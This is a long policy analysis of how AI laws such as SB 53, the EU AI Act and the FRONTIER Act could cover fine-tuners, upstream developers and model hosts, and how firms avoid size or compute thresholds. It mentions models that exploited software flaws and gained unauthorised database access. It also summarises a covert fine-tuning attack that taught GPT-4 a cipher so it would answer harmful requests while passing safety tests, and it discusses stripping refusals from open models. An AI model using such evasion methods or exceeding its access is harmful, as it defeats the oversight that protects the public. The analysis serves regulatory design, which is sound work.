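Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) notes that California's earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, set a 72-hour limit, as did New York's bill when it first passed.

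The Californian form requires only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A small team could complete the form in an hour or two once it knew what had happened, and can amend the report later. The EU code requires much more, including the chain of events and the planned response. Signatories must then update the report at least every four weeks and file a final version, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. They may leave gaps if they say what they don't yet know, but small signatories get no extra time.

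The FRONTIER Act would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Its sponsors' summary gives no reporting deadline. The bill's daily fines could apply to a frontier developer of any size, whereas ZwillGen describes California's penalties as applying only to large frontier developers. For a start-up, whether it can be fined may matter more than a few days' difference in the deadline.

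Developers also worry about what happens to a report after they file it. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and under the EU code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither rule protects a developer from a lawsuit over the harm itself.

Secrecy can delay warnings to other developers who use the same base model. In California, they might learn of a fault only from an annual summary with the details removed, unless officials or the developer warned them sooner. CalMatters (2025) reports that even state legislators may receive redacted reports. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the law for leaving unclear what consequences a report will have.

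There is little experience with incident reporting to judge by. The portal run by California's Office of Emergency Services accepts confidential reports from the public as well as developers, but the state's first summary is not due until 1 January 2027. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on carrying out California's SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that the state will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report mentions models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such an event might not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 if nobody was hurt and the damage was limited.

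### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a security law for software and connected devices, shows how legislators can keep a reporting duty but reduce the penalties for small firms. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident.

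The farm-software company may count as a manufacturer because of the programs it sells, but a model that no longer refuses requests would not in itself be a flaw that someone is exploiting.

Micro and small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 employees, must still send the early warning. But they face no administrative fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, according to Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline*. This relief makes sense because a firm with nobody on duty at weekends can easily miss a one-day deadline, and the authorities still get a report by the third day. A firm with 60 employees can be fined, although it may have nobody on duty at weekends either.

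The Act also has a separate category for open-source "stewards". Kaamel, a compliance company, describes a steward as an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source software and keeps it viable. This is typically a foundation that maintains a widely used program. Stewards need a written security policy and must cooperate with regulators, but they don't have to certify the software, and they face no administrative fines. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, they have to report incidents only to the extent that they take part in development.

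According to opensourcesolutions.pro, stewards must start reporting in September 2026, but *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) gives 11 December 2027. The later date is more convincing because the stewards' duties are in a different article from the one that took effect early.

A similar category would suit a university group that maintains an open-weight model. The group would need a safety policy and a contact address, and it would report problems it knew about without risking a fine. The category would not suit someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals and uploads the result, since exempting them from fines would remove what little deterrent there is. An AI law could limit the category to organisations that publish before-and-after results.

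Under the reporting system, a manufacturer files once on ENISA's website, and the national response team that receives the report passes it to the other countries where the product is available. Markovic reports that the first version works only in English and only through a web form. A firm that picks the wrong national team may have to file again. The system will accept voluntary reports of near misses in a later phase, although these could be the most useful reports for AI, because a fine-tuner may notice a dangerous fault before anyone is harmed.

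Guidance also came late. The Commission published its first practical guidance, with 67 examples and flowcharts, only about six weeks before the duty began, according to TechInformed. There seem to be no figures yet on how many small firms have reported or how good their reports are.

*In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, who argues that "the biggest obstacle isn't paperwork, it's visibility", because many companies don't know which outside components their products contain. Finite State sells products that address this problem, but the point is plausible and applies to fine-tuners too. A developer that hasn't recorded which base model it used can't tell whether someone else's incident affects its own product.

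### Few reports, or poor ones

The main objection to including small developers is that they would file few reports and many would be useless. Experience with data breach reporting offers some support for this, since many breaches go unreported and a large share of the notices concern misdirected letters and emails. Publishers of open-weight models have the further difficulty that they see none of their users' conversations, because people run the models on their own machines. A regulator would also need staff to sort the serious reports from the trivial ones.

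But even a low reporting rate can reveal a fault that many models share. Suppose 1,000 companies fine-tune the same faulty base model. Each has a 2% chance of noticing a resulting incident in a given year, and only one in ten of those that notice will report it. The chance that the regulator receives at least one report is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^1,000 ≈ 86%

If the law exempts the 950 smallest companies, the chance falls to about 10%. The calculation uses invented rates and assumes that the companies notice incidents independently. It still shows why exempting small developers could delay the discovery of a fault by years, even if most of them would never file a report.

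It is easier to improve the quality of reports than to increase their number. A short form with a fixed list of harms would discourage trivial reports, and officials could ask for details only when a case looked serious. A reporting duty requires almost nothing of a small developer until something goes wrong, so legislators should waive it last. They could remove the fine for an honest late report and still require the report.

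## Placing duties on upstream developers and model hosts

Rules for fine-tuners have to cover thousands of companies and many anonymous accounts. Nearly all of these fine-tuners depend on a much smaller number of organisations, namely the developers of popular base models, companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, and sites such as Hugging Face that host models. A regulator could put some of the duties on those organisations instead.

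| Organisation | What it can see | What it can control | Where its control ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | The training data, and the model with and without its safeguards | What the model learns, how thoroughly to test it, whether to publish the parameters | When other people download the parameters |
| Fine-tuning service | The customer's account, training data and finished model | Which jobs to accept, which models to keep running | When the customer takes the parameters elsewhere |
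| Model host | The uploaded files, the uploader's description, the number of downloads | Labels, conditions of access, removal | When people have copies or use another site |

### The case for starting upstream

Williams and colleagues compare three options. A government could regulate fine-tuners directly, require upstream developers to reduce the risks of later modifications, or add no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer negligence law.

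Direct regulation would let an authority act against the person who made a dangerous change, and honest fine-tuners would know what to do. But some fine-tuners would leave the market and others would ignore the rules. The researchers also worry that if thousands of firms had to write safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use), there might be too few experts to write them well or check them.

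Upstream rules cover fewer firms and build on what several large developers already do, but they leave the authority unable to act against a fine-tuner. A large developer could set up a subsidiary to train on data that the parent company isn't allowed to use. Developers who had to answer for their customers' modifications might ban most modifications, or store customers' conversations for long periods. Many upstream measures, such as cutting off a customer, don't work for open models.

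Williams and colleagues conclude that governments should publish guidance now and that any rules for upstream developers should address later modifications. They would add duties for fine-tuners only where fine-tuners could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Under the test they sketch, the law must already cover the base model, and the fine-tuner must either have knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way or have another reason to think the change could be dangerous, such as a warning from the upstream developer or a large gain in a high-risk skill. Fine-tuners who met this test would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable.

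Unlike the EU's one-third rule, this legal test covers someone who uses almost no compute to strip the refusals from a leading model. But because of the word "knowingly," the developers of the clinical assistant that lost a third of its refusals would have no duties if they had never measured its refusals. That would give fine-tuners a reason not to test. Requiring a short refusal test would remove that reason. The legal test also exempts every modification of a base model below the law's threshold, however many people download the result.

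### What an upstream developer can do before release

Only the upstream developer can decide what a model learns during its original training. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusals reveals much less dangerous information.

The best evidence for this approach comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. At the chip prices assumed earlier, that much fine-tuning costs less than $20 in computing, so the protection depends on how hard it is to collect the text. Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information they were given, for instance through a search tool.

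Filtering has worked less well for hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Moonshot published the parameters on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so anyone with suitable data can now try to restore the ability that filtering removed.

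The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing one, and a developer can't remove those skills without ruining the model for ordinary programmers. By contrast, few customers need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. A duty to filter training data is therefore easier to justify for biology than for hacking.

An upstream developer can also test how dangerous fine-tuning could make its model, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. One such test serves everyone who builds on the model. Its result can go out of date as fine-tuning methods improve, and by then the developer can't withdraw an open model. Williams and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin, or buffer. Suppose a developer would withhold any model that scored 60% or more on a test of weapons knowledge. If fine-tuning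 had raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 points, the developer would lower that threshold to 45%.

Fine-tuners benefit from an upstream developer's safety results only if they receive them. If the EU ended its open-source exemption from documentation duties for safety results alone, upstream developers would have little extra work, because they would be publishing work they had already done.

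### Fine-tuning services

A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers has more control than anyone else in the chain. It can inspect the training data, test the finished model and refuse to run it. Williams and colleagues suggest requiring such companies to look for training data on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, check who their customers are, and revoke access when a customer has damaged a model's safeguards. They also mention limiting the compute used for fine-tuning, for example to 10% of what was used to train the base model. Such a limit would not prevent fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals, because that takes far less compute.

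Inspecting fine-tuning data is not enough either, because harmless data can weaken refusals and attackers can disguise harmful data. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Halawi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-4 a code, then trained it on harmful requests and answers written in that code. No single example looked dangerous, and the resulting model complied with harmful requests written in the code while still passing ordinary safety tests.

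To detect accidental damage, the service could test the model's refusals before and after every job. A test with 300 requests would cost about $9 in computing at the prices assumed earlier. The 100-million-token fine-tune in the earlier example costs about $28, so the test would add about a third to the bill. The customer would not have to choose questions or learn testing software. For small commercial fine-tuners, this may be the easiest way to meet a testing duty.

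Some services let customers download the finished parameters. Once a customer has downloaded them, the service has no more control over their use than the publisher of an open-weight model has, so it should run the test before releasing them.

### Model hosts

A host knows how many people download a model but little about how it was made. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, proposes that distributors answer for a model's provenance and the integrity of its files. For provenance, a host could require uploaders to name the base model and check the answer by comparing the two models' parameters. This would also give regulators a better record of which models derive from which.

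Hosts could do more at a reasonable cost. On Hugging Face, about 44,000 repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Running the $9 refusal test on all of them would cost about $400,000, although large models would cost more than average. The host could show the result on each model's page and test new models once they passed a certain number of downloads. The test would cover anonymous publishers, whom no other rule covers well. People who want a model without refusals could use the scores to find one, but many publishers already put "uncensored" in the title.

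Removing a model is less effective. *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (Harris, 2023) describes GPT-4chan, which its creator trained to imitate the hate speech on the message board 4chan. Hugging Face took it down only after more than 1,500 downloads, and copies remained available elsewhere. Removal makes a model harder for casual users to find, but a determined attacker will still get it.

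Hosts also need to know what to remove. Security researchers use models that don't refuse requests for legitimate work, and a host can't easily tell which versions are too dangerous to publish. The decision is simpler when the law defines the forbidden model. For example, a 2025 British bill proposed an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

### When a rule for one party lowers total safety

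Putting a duty on one company can change how much another company does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between an upstream developer and a company that adapts its model. In its simplest form, the game runs as follows:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
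3. The upstream developer builds a model with safety level b, at a cost of b².
4. The fine-tuner raises the level to s, at a cost of (s − b)².
5. The product earns revenue equal to s, because customers pay more for a safer product.

If the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are:

Upstream developer: s/2 − b²

Fine-tuner: s/2 − (s − b)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. Suppose the law makes only the fine-tuner responsible for bringing the product to 0.49, slightly less than the companies would have achieved anyway. The upstream developer can then stop investing in safety, because the fine-tuner must make up the difference and can just afford to.

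| Minimum safety level | Upstream developer's level | Final level | Upstream profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the fine-tuner only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 upstream, 1 for the fine-tuner | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss of safety is tiny in this example but can be larger. With these costs and an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the fine-tuner makes the product less safe than having no rule. Near the bottom of that range, the final safety level is almost a quarter lower than with no rule.

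The last row shows a better result for everyone. The companies would not reach it on their own, because each could profit by doing less once the other had committed, but rules for both remove that incentive. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs rise with the square of effort, some weak rule backfires under any split that gives both companies a share. They also solved nearly 50,000 versions in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found that weak rules aimed mainly at the fine-tuner could still backfire.

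The game's assumptions limit how useful its result is to a legislator. The game assumes that everyone obeys the minimum or leaves the market. It also assumes that a fine-tuner can only raise a model's safety, whereas real fine-tuning often lowers it. Finally, it assumes that extra work by the fine-tuner can fully replace work upstream, but a fine-tuner can't replace missing data filtering. Laufer acknowledges in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the game-theoretic model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

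The assumption about revenue matters most for small fine-tuners. Someone who downloads a free open-weight model usually pays its developer nothing. In the game, a developer with no share of the revenue would never invest in safety, so it would have no effort to withdraw. The warning therefore applies better to paid access and fine-tuning services than to free downloads. For those services, it supports placing duties on the provider as well as its customers.

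### Liability for other people's changes

Making upstream developers liable for harm from later fine-tunes would give them a strong reason to be careful, but it could also end open release. If people make 10,000 versions of a free model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a €50 million claim, the original developer's expected cost is €5 million, with no sales revenue to cover it. A university group could not take that risk, and an insurer would struggle to price it because nobody knows what the versions will be.

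California debated placing duties on upstream developers when it considered SB 1047, which was vetoed. An early draft placed all the duties on the original developer and none on people who made derivative models, according to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a forum post from the time. New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California’s and Colorado’s AI Legislation* warned of a chilling effect on model sharing. Legislators later limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported.

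Many open-source developers would apply that idea generally. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) argues that duties should reflect an actor's "actual knowledge and control", and that the law should not make developers police everything others do with their work. The Drupal founder's essay argues that a government should be allowed to block a release only if clear evidence shows that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

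Harris, a former Meta employee, takes the opposite view and wants developers to be liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", with no exemption for open models. Meta published Llama 2 with a 27-page guide to responsible use, and others soon published an uncensored version. After many such cases, any upstream developer can foresee that someone will remove its model's refusals.

The two positions conflict less over testing than over liability. An upstream developer knows that people will remove its model's refusals, and it controls whether to publish the model, so on Slater's own principle it should have to test the model without refusals before release. But it doesn't know what a particular stranger will do with the model two years later and can't control it, so holding the developer liable for every such act would go too far.

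### California's age-signal law

California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 shows what can go wrong when a law assumes that one company controls a product. From January 2027, the provider of an operating system must ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but many versions of Linux, a free operating system, come from volunteers who run no central accounts. Slater adds that the law also appeared to make people who had only contributed code to a larger system responsible for the age signal.

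Legislators passed amendments to the law in August 2026, and the governor signed them in September. The new text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), applies only to operating systems with an account setup feature and excludes software components not offered to consumers as separate apps. It also exempts anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. The digital-rights group EFF dropped its opposition to the bill, partly because of the exemption.

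Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that the exemption covers the distributor and not just the open-source product, so Microsoft and Google, which both publish some open-source applications, could try to use it. Under a literal reading, publishing one such application could exempt a company's whole operating system. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the law with hardly anyone to regulate, but no court had ruled on it by September. An AI law should exempt the release of a particular open model rather than the company that releases it.

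The reason for the exemption also applies only partly to AI. A volunteer project without user accounts cannot practically collect users' ages, and most children use commercial devices that the law still covers. But the publisher of a fine-tuned model can test it before release, and a similar exemption for AI would cover open models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

### When nobody is answerable

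Exemptions can each be reasonable but together leave no one with a duty to prevent harm. The upstream developer may be exempt because it did not make the dangerous change, the fine-tuner because it is too small for the law to cover, and the host because it only stored the file. Harris wrote in 2023 that it was "unclear at best" whether anyone was liable for wrongdoing that such models enable.

Ordinary negligence law fills part of the gap, because it applies to firms of any size. The injured person generally has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Omitting the precaution is negligent if:

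B < P × L

Here L is the size of the loss and P is the reduction in its probability. Suppose a €4,000 test would have cut the chance of a €2 million accident by half a percentage point. The expected saving is €10,000, so the farm-software company should have run the test. For a hobby model with a handful of users, P might be a hundred times smaller, and the same test would not be worth requiring. Negligence law thus adjusts to the risk without a threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment, supporters of SB 1047 made a related point when they said its "reasonable care" standard echoed existing law.

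Williams and colleagues expect fine-tuners to be easier to hold liable than upstream developers in one respect, because someone who adapts a model to a single field can better foresee its dangers. But they doubt that negligence law is enough. The injured person knows little about how the developer built the model, courts develop new rules slowly, and contracts can shift the cost from one company to another. A ten-person company may also be unable to pay for a serious accident, which weakens its reason to prevent one.

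Legislators can make negligence law more useful with little effort. Official guidance that recommends a before-and-after test would give courts a standard to judge by, and a fine-tuner who skipped the test would find it harder to claim reasonable care. The law should also state that an exemption from its duties does not protect anyone from a lawsuit. California's age-signal law has a similar clause, under which its protections add to those of other laws.

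None of this helps against an anonymous publisher, such as the account behind the uncensored Qwen model with 1.73 million downloads. A rule could require hosts to verify a publisher's identity once a model passed, say, 100,000 downloads, and to disclose it only to a court. Some publishers would move to sites without such a rule, and some honest ones have good reasons to stay anonymous. But the rule would affect few accounts, and it would give an injured person someone to sue.

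## How firms avoid size-based and compute-based rules

Any duty that applies only to some developers gives them a reason to stay outside it. Some do so lawfully, as when a start-up ends a training run just below a compute threshold or turns away European customers. Reporting a false compute figure, however, is a violation. Inspections and fines can deter false reports but have no effect on lawful adjustment, which legislators can reduce only by moving the cutoff, making it more gradual, or making the duty less burdensome.

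| What the developer does | Lawful? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stops training just below the threshold | Yes | Duties that rise gradually |
| Withholds a model from a market | Yes | Cheaper duties |
| Divides work or spending among affiliates | Usually, unless the law counts them together | Joint counting |
| Reports too little compute or too few staff | No | Checks against independent records |
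| Publishes without a name to escape a duty | No | Tests and identity checks by hosts |

### Bunching

Economists detect avoidance by counting the firms of each size. Normally the number falls smoothly, with slightly fewer firms at 49 employees than at 48, and slightly fewer again at 50. If a duty starts at 50 employees and far more firms than expected have 49, a pattern economists call bunching, some of them are probably avoiding the duty.

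To measure how many firms stay below a threshold to avoid a rule, researchers fit a smooth curve to the sizes of firms well away from the threshold, then compare the number of firms it predicts just below the threshold with the actual number. The excess gives some indication of the cost of crossing, since a firm gives up growth only if the duty would cost more than the growth is worth. But to express that cost in money, researchers must also estimate what it costs a firm to stay small, because even a trivial duty will produce a large excess if firms can stay below the threshold at no cost.

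### French firms at 50 employees

French firms must meet several additional requirements once they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, creating a health and safety committee and sharing profits with staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined tax records and found unusually many manufacturers with just under 50 employees and unusually few with 50 to about 58. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47.

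By one estimate, the duties French firms take on at 50 workers cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Only a small part of that cost came all at once. Hiring the 50th worker added about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, or some €6,700, and by 59 workers the total had reached roughly €13,900 a year. The estimated loss to the whole economy was much larger, at 3.4% of GDP, mostly because French wages could not fall far enough to absorb the cost and unemployment rose instead. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3%.

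*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) found that many firms in the bulge at 49 employees had grown past that size but not reported it. The estimates above treat the bulge mainly as firms that chose not to grow. The headcount on a French tax return does not affect the tax due, and firms face no penalty for getting it wrong, but they can face heavy fines for errors in payroll declarations. When the researchers recalculated each firm's size from payroll data, using the same definition as the tax form, the spike at 49 disappeared.

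At the 50-worker threshold, the share of firms declaring fewer workers than they had on their payroll jumped from about 50% to 70%. Firms with 50 workers tended to leave out one, firms with 51 left out two, and so on, which put them all at 49. The under-reporting seems to have worked, since the share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% where the *declared* workforce passed 49, but hardly changed where the actual workforce passed 50. The declared figure is available online, so a union looking for firms without a council would not have noticed the ones that under-reported.

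Garicano and colleagues considered false reporting but thought it unlikely to matter much, given the fines and some 2,190 inspectors. They noted that investment per worker also rose just below the threshold, as it would if firms bought machines instead of hiring. But a firm that employed 52 people and declared 49 would show 6% more investment per worker without any extra investment. Their better defence is that payroll data gave similar cost estimates, because those estimates depend mainly on the shortage of larger firms rather than the spike. The duties probably did keep some firms from growing, but the spike at 49 is mostly evidence of false reporting. Askenazy and colleagues also found that firms that under-reported went on to grow about as fast as the others.

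### American companies below $75 million

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires outside auditors to check a listed company's internal financial controls. Companies are exempt if their public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, is below $75 million. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) uses public float data that a program collected from companies' annual filings for 1993 to 2015.

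There was no detectable bunching before the Act. From 2003 to 2015, the range from $66 million to $75 million contained 151 more observations than the 1,121 expected, so about one in eight companies just below the threshold was there because of it. Nearly all the excess dates from before 2010. Companies and auditors may have learned to do the work more cheaply by then, though the data can't confirm this.

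A company's float for the year depends on its share price on a single day, the last business day of the second quarter. Earlier studies that Dharmapala reviews found that companies near the threshold released bad news in that quarter, cut investment, paid out more cash and classed more of their shares as belonging to insiders. Some of this was lawful, and some was close to misreporting.

Researchers disagree about how large a burden the bunching implies. Dharmapala thinks the modest excess casts doubt on claims that the rules are very costly, but concedes it could also mean that companies find their float hard to reduce. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) models that difficulty and estimates that several such rules together cost the median company 4.1% of its market value. A later summary by Columbia Business School gives 4.3%, with 1.2% to 1.8% near particular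 thresholds. Even these higher estimates explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed American companies.

### Sudden and gradual duties

Suppose a firm's profit is 10% of its revenue, and a duty costing €300,000 a year applies once revenue reaches €10 million. In the gradual version, the firm instead pays 3% of its revenue above €10 million, up to €300,000 a year.

| Revenue | Profit with a sudden duty | Profit with a gradual duty |
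|---|---|---|
| €9.9 million | €990,000 | €990,000 |
| €10.1 million | €710,000 | €1,007,000 |
| €12 million | €900,000 | €1,140,000 |
| €13 million | €1,000,000 | €1,210,000 |
| €20 million | €1,700,000 | €1,700,000 |

With the sudden duty, a firm with €9.9 million in revenue is worse off if it grows to anything below €12.9 million, so it has good reason to stop growing or to move €200,000 of sales into the next year. The gradual duty reduces the reward for growth over a wider range of revenue, but each extra euro still adds seven cents of profit, so a firm never gains by shrinking.

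Since an audit can't be divided into fractions, a regulator can phase in scrutiny by requiring a self-assessment first, then an outside review every three years, and a yearly review only for the largest developers. Obligations still jump at each stage, but by less than they would with a single threshold.

### Staying below a compute threshold

Compute is much easier to adjust than a workforce. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations can drop below the American threshold of 10^26 by training about 6% less. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI estimated, that gives up only about three weeks of improvement. Few developers have much reason to do this, though, because the duties just above the threshold are so light. Too few developers have trained models of that size for economists to measure bunching below the threshold yet.

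The European Commission's counting rules also leave ways to stay below the threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer that trains a small model to imitate a larger one need not count the compute that went into the larger one. It must count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including examples it later discards, but not the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data. On a plain reading, a developer that used 8 × 10^24 operations for training and 3 × 10^24 to generate data could drop below the threshold by publishing the data.

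The Commission also accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. A developer whose true total was 1.2 × 10^25 could report 9.5 × 10^24 and remain within the margin. The developer must use its best judgement and document its assumptions, so deliberately choosing a low estimate would be a breach, but it would be hard to prove. Outsiders can roughly check the compute reported for an open-weight model from its parameter count and training data. Many developers of closed models publish neither, so a lack of known cases of under-reporting would be weak evidence that reports are accurate. Invoices for chips or cloud computing are the closest equivalent of French payroll records, and a regulator could ask for them only when a reported figure looked implausible.

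### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer can also try to keep its model out of a jurisdiction. Tencent's 2024 licence for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model, does not permit use in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta's terms for Llama 4 do not license the model to companies based in the EU, but they let Europeans use products that contain it. Both developers are very large, so these licences are not evidence that small firms do the same.

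Under the Commission's guidelines, when a company builds another developer's model into a product and sells it in the EU, the upstream developer normally remains the model's provider, even if it supplied the model outside the EU. But if the upstream developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products, the company that brings the model into the EU inside its own product becomes the provider. Tencent's wording probably meets this condition, but Meta's probably doesn't because it allows for European users.

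If the farm-software company built its advice tool on an excluded model, it could therefore have to produce the full documentation required of a provider, even though it never trained the model. The guidelines don't limit its duties to its own changes, as they do under the one-third rule. The company probably couldn't claim the open-source exemption either, because a licence that excludes a whole region doesn't grant everyone the necessary rights. If the base model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the company would also have to evaluate systemic risks.

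The rule has a sound purpose, because without it an excluded model could circulate in Europe with nobody responsible for it. The importing company also chose the model, and probably broke the licence. But a small company can do this unknowingly, because many fine-tuners replace the original licence with a looser one, and the modified copy it downloads may not mention the restriction. Hosts could prevent most of these mistakes by showing the original model's regional limits on every derivative's page.

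### Withheld, foreign and anonymous releases

Some companies avoid a market's rules by withholding a product there. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, although the dispute was mainly about training on personal data. A large company that does this loses some sales, but a start-up with mostly European customers would lose most of its business. Withholding a model also doesn't always avoid EU rules, because the Commission treats a model as being on the EU market if its developer uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

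Moving abroad doesn't end a developer's duties, since the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are. Uploading a model to a public site where people in the EU can download it counts as placing it on the market, and the provider is normally the uploader rather than the host. But the rules cover only supply in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist may have no duties to avoid. Anonymous release is therefore not in itself a sign of evasion. Whoever released the uncensored Qwen model probably had no duties under these rules.

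### Counting companies together

Counting affiliates together stops a company from avoiding a threshold by dividing its revenue or spending among subsidiaries. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives, does this, but its definition of an affiliate covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" and does not mention direct control. American securities rules, which Dharmapala quotes, cover control exercised "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries". A court might well read the bill the same way, but adding one word would remove the doubt.

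Splitting up the training itself would do little to avoid the bill's requirements, because a model's compute total includes both the original run and later training. The EU guidelines similarly treat anyone who has a model developed on their behalf as its provider. When a consortium releases a model, the provider is usually the coordinator.

Counting affiliated companies together burdens start-ups with large shareholders. The AI Act already excludes these start-ups from simplified quality management. Complicated ownership rules also seem to have caused honest mistakes under REACH. A test based on majority control is easier to apply, although it lets a large company keep a 49% stake in an exempt company. For cheap duties such as a refusal test, the regulator doesn't need to check who owns the company.

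The bill also makes it harder for a developer to evade a suspension by forming a new company or slightly altering the model. An emergency order suspending a model binds the developer's affiliates and successors. It normally covers fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions, and later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs. An unrelated fine-tuner seems to be bound only if it knows of the order and acts together with the developer.

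### Counting over several years

Companies can easily influence a single-year test. A company with $505 million in revenue could escape California's heavier duties for a year by moving $6 million of December sales into January. The FRONTIER Act instead adds up 36 months and repeats the calculation at the start of every month, so delaying an invoice helps for only about a month.

Such a long window also keeps a shrinking company in the tier. A developer that spent $1.1 billion evenly over 2026 and then stopped would still meet the spending test more than two years later. That is reasonable for a company of that size, but start-ups subject to a multi-year test should be able to apply to leave the tier earlier.

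### Grace periods

A growing company needs time to prepare for its first audit. Until 2019, French firms took on most of the 50-employee duties after having at least 50 employees for 12 months out of three years, and then had another year to comply. A 2019 law made some duties, including profit-sharing, apply only after five consecutive years with at least 50 employees. This protects a firm that hires for a brief rush of orders, but the count restarts if the firm drops to 49 employees for a single year.

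Five years would be too long for AI, because developers replace most models much sooner. After the law's first year, the FRONTIER Act gives a newly large developer 90 days to publish a risk framework, register and hire an auditor. A company with a billion dollars to spend can manage that, but a year would be more realistic for a smaller company facing its first outside review, as long as incident reporting and basic tests apply from the start.

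The Commission took a less formal approach when its rules for AI models took effect in August 2025. It told developers releasing their first model with systemic risk to report any difficulties, and promised them "particular consideration" but gave no date.

### Registration and self-reporting

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers must register each year and name their owners, down to 5% stakes in private companies, which helps officials find affiliates. But a developer that falsely claims to be below the tier would not register. The fine for failing to register or for filing false information is $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking the reporting rules.

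It would help more if every developer above the compute threshold filed a much shorter form with a name, a contact address and an estimate of compute. A regulator should register each publisher of fine-tuned models once instead of registering every model. Even a short form would miss anyone who doesn't want officials to find them.

Developers are also more likely to admit a fault if this reduces the penalty. Suppose officials would discover an unreported breach one time in ten, and the fine is €100,000. The expected fine for staying silent is €10,000, so a company that thought only about fines would not report the breach unless reporting cut the fine by more than 90%.

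The FRONTIER Act offers no leniency for self-reporting. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, and participating state attorneys general can also sue for penalties. By contrast, the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine for a company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, though it can still recover whatever the company gained by not complying. An AI law could copy this for small developers, but it should exclude anyone who removed safeguards on purpose and leave injured people free to sue.

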